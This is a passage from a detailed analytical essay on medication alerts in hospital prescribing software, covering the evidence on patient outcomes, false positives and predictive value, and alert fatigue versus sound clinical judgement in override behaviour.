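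Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of the effect, which counting favourable studies doesn't measure. Their paper, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, pooled studies that compared interaction alerts with similar care without them. They searched up to the end of 2024 and found only eight studies, seven of them randomised, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts roughly doubled the odds of the desired change in prescribing (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27), though the interval only just excludes no effect. If 10% of clinicians would have made the change anyway, an effect of this size would raise that to about 19%.

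### Whether patients do better

Holbrook and colleagues found no clear benefit to patients. The odds ratio for the adverse interactions the alerts targeted was 0.86, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.34, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction or a moderate increase. Deaths were slightly more common with alerts (0.14% against 0.07%), but that amounts to a few dozen deaths at most and could easily be chance. In one study, patients with alerts left hospital three hours earlier, a difference Holbrook and colleagues call possibly irrelevant.

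*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* has more favorable findings. Its abstract reports better patient outcomes in seven of ten studies (the main text counts 11), including fewer falls and less kidney damage. One of the seven is a Dutch intensive-care trial in which patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*.

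The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Holbrook and colleagues looked only at interaction alerts, which have one of the weaker records of improving prescribing, while the other review included alerts on kidney function and on doses for older patients. It also accepted weaker study designs, and one of its seven successes was a shorter QT interval rather than an avoided injury. That review concludes that better prescribing seems to benefit patients, but 84% of its studies did not report patient outcomes, and researchers may be more likely to report an outcome that improved.

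Changing a prescription can also do harm. One study in the review found more surgical infections after an alert that shortened courses of preventive antibiotics. In another, an alert that was nearly a hard stop delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Both alerts would look successful in a study that measured only prescribing.

AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, which draws mostly on earlier systematic reviews, rates the evidence that these systems reduce medication errors as moderate and the evidence that they reduce adverse drug events as low. The ratings cover order entry and alerts together, so they may overstate the evidence for alerts alone. AHRQ adds that the net benefit is hard to estimate because studies usually report benefits and harms separately.

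Giving clinicians more time to consider the advice does not obviously solve the problem. In two large trials, software helped clinicians review all of an older patient's drugs instead of interrupting a single order. According to *Digital and artificial intelligence-assisted medication management for older adults with chronic diseases*, drug-related hospital admissions fell by 5% in one trial and the odds of an unplanned admission or death fell by 12% in the other, but neither result was statistically significant.

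### From an order to a harm prevented

An alert prevents harm only if the order contains an error, the software flags it, the clinician heeds the alert, and the error would otherwise have hurt the patient. The number of harms prevented is the number of orders multiplied by the share that meets each condition in turn.

Suppose clinicians write 100,000 orders, and 1% of them contain a preventable error. The software flags 60% of the errors, clinicians heed 10% of those alerts, and 5% of the errors would have caused harm. Then:

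100,000 × 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3 harms prevented

Without the alerts, the 1,000 errors would have caused 50 harms, so the software prevents 6% of those harms. The first two shares are guesses. The 5% is close to the difference that Edrees and colleagues found between inappropriate and appropriate overrides. As for the 10%, *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that clinicians accepted between 2.2% and 43.1% of high-severity interaction alerts, depending on the drugs.

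Suppose the software raises 10,000 alerts, of which 600 point to real errors. The table compares this starting point with three possible changes.

| | Starting point | Clinicians accept 2,000 more irrelevant alerts | Hospital deletes 7,500 irrelevant alerts that clinicians always override | Clinicians accept as many alerts as before but choose better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
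| Alerts accepted | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Override rate | 90% | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| Real errors corrected | 60 | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| Harms prevented | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 |

The override rate falls in both middle columns, but no extra harm is prevented. Accepting more irrelevant alerts could even make patients worse off. If one in 500 of the 2,000 patients who needlessly lose a drug is harmed, that is four harms, more than the three that the alerts prevent. Deleting alerts saves clinicians time, but it makes patients safer only if clinicians then pay more attention to the remaining alerts. In the last column, the override rate is 90%, the same as in the first, but the alerts prevent five times as much harm.

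Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) made a similar estimate from real alerts. They took 279,476 prescriptions that had triggered alerts in Massachusetts clinics and asked an expert panel how likely common interactions were to injure the patient. From the panel's answers, they estimated that the alerts probably prevented 402 adverse drug events, including 49 potentially serious ones, with a wide interquartile range of 133 to 846. That is one event prevented per 695 alerts, although Weingart and colleagues report one per 331, presumably for a narrower set. The estimates rest on the panel's opinions about likely injuries, since nobody followed the patients.

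The panel also thought that 10% of the alerts accounted for about 60% of the events. Clinicians who heeded only those alerts would override the other 90% and still get most of the benefit.

The same arithmetic helps explain why trials can find that alerts change prescribing without finding a clear change in harm. At the starting point in the table, the alerts reduce harm from 50 to 47 cases per 100,000 orders. A trial would need about 17 million orders to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, and nearly 190,000 orders to have the same chance of detecting a halving. The eight studies that Holbrook and colleagues pooled are too small to rule out such a modest benefit, though their results make a halving of adverse interactions unlikely.

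## False positives and the rarity of real errors

Most orders that clinicians write are safe. Even a check that judges 90% of orders correctly will therefore produce mostly false alerts, because it will wrongly flag many of the thousands of safe orders and there are few harmful ones to catch.

The arithmetic needs four quantities:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful orders that trigger an alert.
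- *Specificity* is the share of safe orders that go through without one.
- The *base rate* is the share of all orders that are harmful.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that point to a real problem.

A vendor can measure sensitivity and specificity by running the software on test orders. Clinicians learn something closer to the positive predictive value from seeing the alerts in daily use, as Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) argue in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*.

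### A fairly accurate check that is usually wrong

Suppose clinicians write 10,000 orders, 1% of them are harmful, and the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Of the 100 harmful orders, 90 trigger an alert. Of the 9,900 safe orders, 10% trigger one too, which makes 990. Clinicians see 1,080 alerts, and only 90 of them (8.3%) are right. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

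The numerator is the share of orders that get a true alert, and the denominator is that share plus the share that get a false one. The table changes one quantity at a time.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 100 | 990 | 9.2% |
| Specificity rises to 99.1% | 90 | 89 | 50% |
| Base rate rises to 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |

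Catching every harmful order would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the software would have to flag fewer than one safe order in 100, which is hard for a rule that uses little more than two drug names. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low predictive value.

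The last row uses the same software as the first, on a ward where errors are ten times as common. In their experiments, Manzey and colleagues kept a simulated alarm's sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 60%, and varied its predictive value from 10% to 90% just by changing how often faults occurred (from about 5% of cases to about 82%, by the formula above). So a hospital can't judge a rule by its accuracy alone, because a rule that works in a kidney unit may be nearly useless in a fracture clinic.

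The invented figures are close to those from the emergency department in Seoul, where the software raised alerts on 10.5% of 374,133 orders, against 10.8% in the example, and reviewers judged 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) relevant to the patient. The resemblance is partly luck. Park and colleagues sampled often-overridden alerts, which they expected to be less relevant than the rest, so 7.3% probably understates the share of relevant alerts across the whole system. But the 20 drugs in the sample, out of 728 that triggered alerts, accounted for about 44% of all the alerts physicians saw. Fifteen of the 20 alerts concerned doses, including doses of adrenaline, and an emergency department has more reason than most to prescribe outside the usual range.

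### Faulty rules, old records and irrelevant warnings

A false positive can come from a rule that misfires, an out-of-date patient record, or a correct rule that doesn't matter for the particular patient. All three lower the predictive value in the same way, but a hospital has to fix each one differently.

Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty rules at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. They left out interaction and allergy alerts. Of about 1,500 other interruptive alerts, 11 produced nearly half of all the overrides in the first half of 2023. One told nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It fired if a diagnosis such as depression appeared anywhere in the patient's problem list, whatever the reason for admission, and nurses took no action on 98% of its 141,431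 appearances. Another, which staff overrode 99% of the time, reminded them to verify the drugs a patient took at home, but it also fired when physicians opened the list before pharmacists had reviewed it.

A rule can also go wrong without anyone changing it. Overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023, around the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software.

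"Malfunction" is a broad label in this study, though. Mayo's expert panel attributed four of the eight alerts with steadily high override rates to regulation. One was a reminder to complete the paperwork for a blood transfusion. Those alerts worked as the hospital intended, but the nurses ignored them.

The allergy alerts at Birmingham are a good example of outdated data. In 52% of them, the patient had received the drug after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues think the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts on this basis. The lower figure seems easier to defend, since a dose given before the allergy entry may be the one that caused the reaction. Even for doses given afterward, the study did not check whether the patient reacted to the drug.

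Overriding an alert does not correct the record behind it. Birmingham's prescribers gave "Allergy information not correct" as their reason for only 469 overrides, or 0.4%. In 56% of alerts, the patient received the same drug in a later order, which could set off the same alert again.

The best evidence on correct but irrelevant warnings comes from Erlangen University Hospital in Germany. For *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) had pairs of pharmacists review all the alerts that the software labelled severe and all those for duplicate drugs, 647 in total. The pharmacists judged first whether each alert was medically correct, and then whether it mattered for the patient. For example, an alert that candesartan and spironolactone together can raise potassium to a dangerous level is correct, but the pharmacists counted it as irrelevant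 if the patient's potassium was normal.

The content of 535 alerts (82.7%) was judged correct, but only 105 of those alerts mattered for the patient, giving a positive predictive value of 16%. Correct but irrelevant warnings made up 430 of the 542 false positives. None of the allergy alerts mattered. The hospital had tried to prevent irrelevant alerts by reviewing all 19 of the software's checks and switching off 12 before introducing it.

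As the potassium example shows, whether an alert is "irrelevant" depends partly on timing. A normal result today does not rule out a high one next week, particularly if the patient has just started the second drug. Someone who thinks the alert is meant to prompt another blood test could reasonably count it as a true positive, which would raise the predictive value. Still, many patients take such combinations for years under regular monitoring, and an alert that doesn't account for the monitoring adds nothing for them.

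Repairing faulty rules would not have helped much at Erlangen, because removing all 112 alerts with wrong content would have raised the predictive value only from 16% to just under 20%.

### When heeding an alert is worthwhile

A low predictive value does not by itself justify ignoring alerts, because a missed error can cost much more than a needless change. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is right, *C* the cost of heeding a false alert, and *H* the harm avoided by heeding a true one. *C* includes the clinician's time and any disadvantage to the patient of a different drug. Heeding an alert gains *H* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile on average when

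p × H > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

If *H* is five times *C*, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%. The alerts in the example are right 8.3% of the time, so a clinician does better overriding all of them than following all of them. If *H* is 50 times *C*, the threshold falls to 1/51, or about 2%, and overriding everything is a serious mistake. The two policies break even when *H* is 11 times *C*, because there are 11 false alerts for every true one.

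*H* is an average over all harmful orders, most of which injure nobody. If 5% cause an injury, as in the earlier calculation of harms prevented, then *H* = 5*C* means that an injury is 100 times as bad as a needless change, and *H* = 50*C* means that it is 1,000 times as bad. A ratio of 1,000 doesn't seem excessive for a major stomach bleed compared with a few minutes of rewriting an order, but even 100 looks too high for a mild rash. Overriding every alert of one type could therefore be sensible, while doing the same for another type in the same hospital could be reckless. This is the basic argument for filtering alerts by severity.

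Clinicians can also check the patient's record before deciding. The next table shows the net benefit for all 1,080 alerts, subtracting a tenth of *C* for each check and assuming that a check always gives the right answer.

| | Net benefit if H = 5C | Net benefit if H = 50C |
|---|---|---|
| Override every alert | 0 | 0 |
| Heed every alert | −540C | 3,510C |
| Check every alert, then decide | 342C | 4,392C |

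Checking is the best policy in both columns, so overriding every alert at *H* = 5*C* is reasonable only when true alerts are hard to tell from false ones. At that ratio, checking stops being worthwhile once its burden exceeds about 0.42*C*, which could easily happen if the clinician has to search through old notes.

The clinician who decides whether to heed an alert loses the time it takes, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed error. A clinician under pressure may therefore give the time more weight than the patient would, and override alerts that are worth heeding overall. Designers tend to err the other way, toward too many alerts. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, attribute the many false alarms in safety-related work to a "fail-safe approach", in which designers set thresholds very low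 to miss as few critical events as possible.

### How people respond to alarms that are often false

Under the formula, a person who cannot tell alarms apart should heed all of them if *p* is above the threshold and none if it is below. In laboratory studies, many people do not behave this way.

The cry-wolf effect is the idea that false alarms make people ignore later ones. In the experiments behind *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how false alarms affected fear and protective behaviour. Participants received a series of warnings before an electric shock. In some experiments they could protect themselves at any point before the shock, and most of those who did so acted straight after the first warning.

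*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which 138 students did a demanding task while alarms interrupted them. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which is called *probability matching*. About 10% responded to all or none.

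Probability matching wastes effort and misses problems. In the example of 1,080 alerts, a clinician would heed 8.3% of them, or 90 alerts, more or less at random, and only seven or eight of those would be true. The net benefit is a twelfth of that from heeding every alert, so probability matching loses 45*C* if *H* is 5*C* and gains about 290*C*, rather than 3,510*C*, if *H* is 50*C*. Overriding every alert would do better in the first case, and heeding every alert would do better in the second. The override rate would not reveal the problem, because a clinician who heeded only the 90 true alerts would have the same rate, 91.7%.

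*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that matching persists even when money is at stake and there is no pattern to exploit, but that many matchers rate the consistent strategy as superior once they hear it described. Matchers also score lower on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Matching seems to be a quick, intuitive response, which is worrying for a decision that clinicians often make in seconds.

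The four experiments by Manzey and colleagues complicate this account. In total, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant and worked on other tasks while an alarm flagged faulty containers. They earned two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so *C* and *H* were equal and the threshold was 50%.

In the first experiment, participants could not check an alarm. The average response rate rose with the alarm's predictive value, much as Bliss and colleagues had found, but most individuals (35 of 56) either responded to at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%. Of the 35 participants for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored almost all of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to almost every one. A mixture of people with extreme habits can thus produce a group average that looks like probability matching, and a hospital's override rate could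 also be an average of such extremes.

In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm, which took about eight seconds, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, nobody ignored nearly all of them. Most participants kept checking, and they made the right decision about 98% of the time. Checking took time from the parallel task, in which participants in the groups with mostly unreliable alarms completed about 60 orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

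Nearly doubling the time needed for a check made little difference in the third experiment. A heavier workload had a larger effect in the fourth, where participants had an additional task and those with the least reliable alarms went back to ignoring most of them.

### From students to clinicians

The finding most likely to carry over to a critic of target nominations is that people respond less to alarms that are usually false. Studies of hospital monitors offer some support. In a study described in The Hospitalist, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues used 210 hours of video to follow nurses' responses to about 5,000 monitor alarms in a children's hospital. In the intensive-care unit, 76% of alarms reflected the patient's true state but only 13% called for action. On the ward, the figures were 41% and 1%. Nurses who had recently had more alarms that needed no action took longer to reach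 the bedside. A later study, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), found an average response time of more than ten minutes, with less than 1% of alarms needing action.

These are correlations, and a nurse with many false alarms may also have had more patients to look after. A slow response may be sensible if the nurse knows the child is fine and has kicked off a sensor.

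The close match between response rates and reliability is less likely to carry over. It doesn't appear in every laboratory study. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants watching road scenes ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low, and cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same when false alarm rates differed.

Birmingham's prescribers don't look like probability matchers either. They overrode 98.7% of allergy alerts when the drug itself was on the patient's allergy list, and 99% when it only belonged to the same class as a listed drug. The rate was 98.9% for drugs the patient had received before and 98.8% for drugs with no such record. The prescribers resemble the students who ignored nearly everything, although nearly all the alerts may have deserved to be overridden.

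The Seoul physicians were apparently more selective than either group, at least when re-orders are counted as overrides. They heeded 46% of the relevant alerts and at most 4% of the irrelevant ones, whereas someone responding at random would have heeded similar shares of both. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because Park and colleagues counted an alert as relevant only if it had helped the physician with the prescription, and an ignored alert would have been less likely to meet that definition.

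Clinicians also know less about the accuracy of their alerts than Manzey's students knew about their alarm. The students practised on 100 cases, with a buzzer to mark each mistake, and then received the alarm's true error rates. A doctor who wrongly overrides an alert may never hear about it, since the patient may come to no harm or may fall ill weeks later under someone else's care. Doctors will therefore learn a lot about false alerts and very little about the true ones they dismissed, so they may well believe the alerts are even less reliable than they are.

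However, doctors know far more about their patients than the students knew about the containers, and they can usually look something up. Their position is therefore closer to the second experiment, where people behaved well, than to the first. Much depends on workload and how long a check takes. A doctor in a quiet clinic with the potassium result on the same screen has little reason to ignore an alert without checking, while an emergency doctor with several patients waiting is closer to the fourth experiment.

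### Harmful orders that trigger no alert

Requiring stronger evidence before the software raises an alert reduces false alerts but also lets more harmful orders through. The table compares the original software with a stricter version, using invented figures and assuming that *H* is 50 times *C*.

| | Original | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% |
| True alerts | 90 | 60 |
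| False alerts | 990 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 38% |
| Harmful orders with no alert | 10 | 40 |
| Net benefit if clinicians heed every alert | 3,510C | 2,901C |
| Net benefit if clinicians match probabilities | about 290C | about 1,090C |

If clinicians heeded every alert, the noisier software would be better, because it catches 30 more harmful orders. But if they heed alerts only about as often as the alerts are right, the stricter software does almost four times as much good. The right threshold depends on how people respond to alerts and on the harm each kind of error does. A designer who assumes people will heed every alert will set the threshold too low.

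The 30 extra misses are hard to notice. Of the orders that trigger no alert, 99.9% are safe with the original software and 99.6% with the stricter version. A clinician could work for years without noticing the difference, whereas 990 false alerts are obvious. Complaints are therefore likely to push a hospital towards fewer alerts, even where that is the wrong choice.

Order-entry systems already miss many harmful orders. US hospitals can test theirs with a tool run by the Leapfrog Group, a patient safety organisation. Staff enter fictitious patients and unsafe orders into the live software and record which orders trigger a warning. According to *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, the orders come from real incidents in which patients were seriously harmed or died.

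In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) compared hospitals' scores with the score their knowledge base, Medi-Span, could achieve. With every alert switched on, Medi-Span caught 94% of the unsafe orders. The hospitals that used it caught 61.1% on average in 2017 and 68.8% in 2019. In 2018 they caught 96.6% of the orders that conflicted with a recorded allergy, 78% of the dangerous drug pairs, and only 22% of the drugs that were unsuitable for the patient's age. They also missed nearly a fifth of the orders that could have killed the patient. More recent scores for hospitals in general are around 75%.

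The researchers attribute the gap to how hospitals set up the product, and two of the five work for the company that sells Medi-Span, which has an interest in that explanation. It is still plausible, because scores varied widely among hospitals with the same record software. In one health system whose 16 hospitals all used the same products, scores ranged from 26% to 89% in 2024. But the 94% measures only sensitivity. The researchers did not count how many false alerts the fully enabled product would raise on ordinary orders, and hospitals switch alerts off largely because there are too many.

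Other misses come from gaps in the data. For example, hospitals often fail to stop orders for drugs that harm a fetus, because most struggle to keep an accurate record of who is pregnant, and the check cannot fire without it.

Hospitals catch unsafe orders best when the danger is an allergy, yet prescribers at Birmingham almost always override allergy alerts, and the Erlangen pharmacists never found them relevant. Checks for age and existing illnesses, which Co and colleagues class as advanced decision support, catch far fewer of the unsafe orders. Many hospitals thus seem to have high sensitivity where most alerts are false, but low sensitivity where a warning might tell the clinician something new.

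The pharmacists at Erlangen also found many problems that the software had not flagged. Of their 244 interventions for 150 patients, 158 (65%) were unrelated to any alert. Some of these might have triggered an alert if the hospital had left more checks on, and others probably needed a person who could read the whole chart. Physicians accepted 92% of all the interventions, including those that began as alerts. The pharmacists had already discarded the irrelevant alerts, which may explain much of the difference from ordinary override rates, but it is also harder to dismiss a colleague at the bedside than an on-screen alert.

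## Alert fatigue as an explanation of overrides

The usual explanation for high override rates is *alert fatigue*, in which people respond properly to alerts less often because they have seen too many of them, or too many irrelevant ones. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* traces the term to "alarm fatigue" in aviation and nuclear power, where false alarms were common. Under this definition, a doctor who dismisses an irrelevant alert has responded properly, even if it is the tenth that day.

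Many authors use the term more loosely. *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the whole problem of general practitioners disregarding reminders. In its summary of Embi and Leonard's 2012 trial, *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, AHRQ uses it for clinicians' tendency to ignore repeated alerts. But if "alert fatigue" only means that clinicians ignore alerts, it can't explain why they ignore them.

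### Desensitisation, overload and sound judgement

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) separate two mechanisms. In *desensitisation*, a clinician becomes less responsive to an alert after seeing it many times. In *overload*, a clinician has too much information, and too little time or attention, to pick out the relevant alerts. Sound judgement can produce the same override rate without either mechanism, when a clinician reads the alerts, correctly finds most of them irrelevant and dismisses those.

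The three explanations make different predictions:

| | Desensitisation | Overload | Sound judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | Overrides of an alert rise as it becomes familiar | No trend unless the load changes | Little change once clinicians know the alert |
| By workload | Little difference | More overrides on busy shifts and when several alerts appear together | Little difference |
| By alert type | Most overrides for the most familiar alerts | Similar rates for all types | Most overrides for the least relevant types |
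| Alerts that matter | Clinicians miss more of them as time passes | Clinicians miss them when busy | Clinicians heed most of them |

The last row describes the most useful test, but few studies have the data for it. A rise in overrides over time is weaker evidence of alert fatigue, because the cry-wolf effect would also cause it, and ignoring alarms that are usually false can be reasonable.

*Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) proposes that overriding becomes a habit, triggered by cues on the screen with little conscious intention. A doctor might correctly judge an alert irrelevant fifty times and then dismiss the fifty-first without reading it. This is harmless if that alert is also irrelevant, but dangerous if it is an important warning that appears in the same box.

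How quickly a doctor closes an alert doesn't show whether they read it. Bittmann, Haefeli and Seidling (2022), in *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, cite one study in which clinicians closed most alerts in under three seconds, and another in which emergency physicians took about seven seconds on average. A doctor can recognise a familiar warning in three seconds, although that is too little time to weigh a new one.

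### How to measure fatigue

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews for an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether it is present. Only one review had such a definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten of the 22 reviews covered override rates, but only three covered whether overrides were appropriate.

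Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. Requiring a sustained fall helps to exclude falls caused by a busy month or a seasonal change. They describe the proposal as hypothetical and say that researchers still need to test it.

The measure is better than an override rate, but it could fail badly where most alerts are irrelevant. Physicians in Seoul would have scored slightly higher if they had ignored every alert. Counting appropriate responses only for relevant alerts would avoid this problem, though a hospital would need to review many alerts to find enough relevant ones.

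A baseline is also hard to get. Many hospitals switched their alerts on years ago, and a doctor who ignored alerts from the first day would show no decline. Few researchers have followed the same system over time. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) included 67 papers. The few that covered more than one point in time did so because they used several methods, not to track changes. The review excluded another 196 papers because they did not report how long the software had been in use.

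Ray and colleagues also suggest comparing types of alert. They argue that fatigue is a more likely explanation if clinicians override every type at a similar rate, because the most relevant type would then have the most inappropriate overrides. Their example is an outpatient study in which interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. They think the clinicians may have underrated interaction alerts in particular, perhaps because those alerts were poorly designed, instead of tiring of alerts in general.

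By this test, general fatigue rarely explains overrides fully. Bittmann and colleagues reviewed seven studies of alert type, and all seven found that acceptance differed between types. At one hospital, prescribers accepted 85.7% of alerts about dangerous combinations with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, but only 25.1% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for patients over 65.

However, similar override rates would not prove fatigue, because all the types of alert might be equally irrelevant. That may well be true of the allergy alerts at Birmingham, where prescribers overrode nearly every alert. Different rates don't rule out fatigue either, because a tired doctor may still accept an alert whose default button cancels the order, or may have tired of some types of alert but not others.

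### Evidence from a million reminders

Ancker and colleagues tested desensitisation and overload using the records of 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts for overdue vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts, which warned of interactions or allergies. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

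Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year.

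If the first of these relationships were causal, adding reminders would soon become self-defeating. Suppose clinicians accept 20% of reminders when they get three per visit. The ratio of 0.70 then gives the following:

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Reminders accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.6% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 0.49 |

The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit, so on this reading the network had already reached the point where a new reminder displaced at least as much benefit as it added.

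But at least part of the relationship probably arises because ignored reminders, like overridden drug alerts, tend to come back. Clinicians who ignore reminders will therefore see more of them, and more repeats, even if the number of reminders has no effect on anyone's behaviour. The study compared clinicians' average rates, so it can't separate this effect from any effect the number of reminders has on behaviour.

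Ancker and colleagues found that workload, measured by the number of patients or visits per year, had no detectable effect on alert acceptance. But annual totals are a poor measure of how rushed a clinician is. Someone who works one hectic day a week has few visits per year, and the study had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

Other studies measured workload in different ways and also found signs of overload. Bittmann and colleagues report that the odds of accepting an alert were about half as high on night shifts at one hospital (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.91). In a large primary care study, clinicians who wrote more electronic prescriptions accepted fewer interaction alerts. Night shifts differ in more than workload, though, since the doctor on duty may not know the patient and may hesitate to change a colleague's plan.

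The most relevant evidence on overload may be a small chart review of warfarin alerts that Ancker and colleagues cite, because it examined inappropriate overrides rather than all overrides. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time. Overload would produce this association, but sound judgement does not explain it.

Ancker's own data on drug alerts provide little evidence about fatigue, because acceptance was below 1% and could hardly fall further, whatever the load. Nurse practitioners accepted only 0.9% of drug alerts, and physicians only 0.2%.

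### Whether response fades with repetition

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by tracking acceptance of six new reminders for at least six months each. If familiarity dulls the response, acceptance should start high and then fall. Only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, followed that pattern. Patients who come in late in the flu season have often had the vaccine elsewhere, so the fall probably had little to do with fatigue. Acceptance of two other reminders rose for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three had no clear trend.

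This is fairly weak evidence against desensitisation. There were only six reminders, none of them was a drug alert, and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year. They may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before any of the six appeared.

Unlike Ancker and colleagues, Embi and Leonard found that doctors responded to alerts less often over time. Their alerts prompted doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial, and the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Desensitisation is a natural explanation, but doctors may also have learned which patients were unlikely to qualify or agree to take part.

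Studies of repeated drug alerts disagree even about the direction of the effect. Bittmann and colleagues list two large studies of interaction alerts:

- In a study of 50,788 alerts in hospitals and primary care, clinicians were more likely to accept repeated alerts (odds ratio 1.30, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.38).
- In a study of 229,663 alerts in primary care, clinicians were far less likely to accept an alert that repeated for the same drug and patient (odds ratio 0.03).

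An odds ratio of 0.03 is a very large effect. If clinicians accepted 20% of first alerts, they would accept fewer than 1% of repeats. The two studies may have measured different kinds of repetition. A doctor who has seen a warning before with other patients may know how to respond to it, while a doctor who sees it again for the same patient has usually already made the decision.

Ancker's figures fit this second account. Clinicians overrode 99.9% of a drug alert's repeats for the same patient that year if they had overridden it the first time, and 58.4% if they had accepted it. For reminders, the figures were 87.9% and 51.9%. If familiarity alone drove the overrides, the first response should not matter so much. Some of the difference will come from clinicians who override everything, but much of it looks like clinicians sticking to a decision about a patient, which is sensible as long as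 the patient's condition has not changed.

### Doctors who see few drug alerts

Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, found that physicians at a large US teaching hospital system overrode most alerts even though they saw few. Over four days, 461 physicians entered 18,354 drug orders and saw 2,455 interaction and allergy alerts, an average of 1.3 per physician per day, and overrode 93% of them. If the volume of alerts caused the overrides, physicians who saw fewer alerts should have overridden a smaller share, but the number of alerts a physician saw explained only 3% of the variation in override rates (R² = 0.03, p = 0.41). Senior physicians did not differ significantly from residents. Bryant and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to the overrides.

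A rate of 1.3 alerts a day seems too low to exhaust anyone, so the study is good evidence against the simplest version of the fatigue explanation. The lack of correlation between alert numbers and override rates is weaker evidence, because the average override rate was 93%, which left physicians with many alerts little room to override more. Four days of alerts are also a poor measure of what a physician has seen over several years. And the statistics do not fit a sample of 461 physicians, for whom an R² of 0.03 would give a p-value below 0.001. They fit about 25 data points, so the researchers may have grouped physicians by the number of alerts they saw.

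The test based on alert types doesn't help much here either. Physicians overrode 95.1% of the interaction alerts and 90.9% of the allergy alerts. The difference was statistically significant, but both rates are so high that they could also reflect indiscriminate dismissal.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* did find that prescribers who triggered more than 20 kidney alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, while those who triggered 20 or fewer overrode 70% on average. But even 60 alerts in three years is fewer than two a month, which seems too few to cause fatigue. A likelier explanation is that some prescribers kept patients with chronic kidney disease on the same drugs and got the same alert at every renewal.

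### Tired of alerts in general

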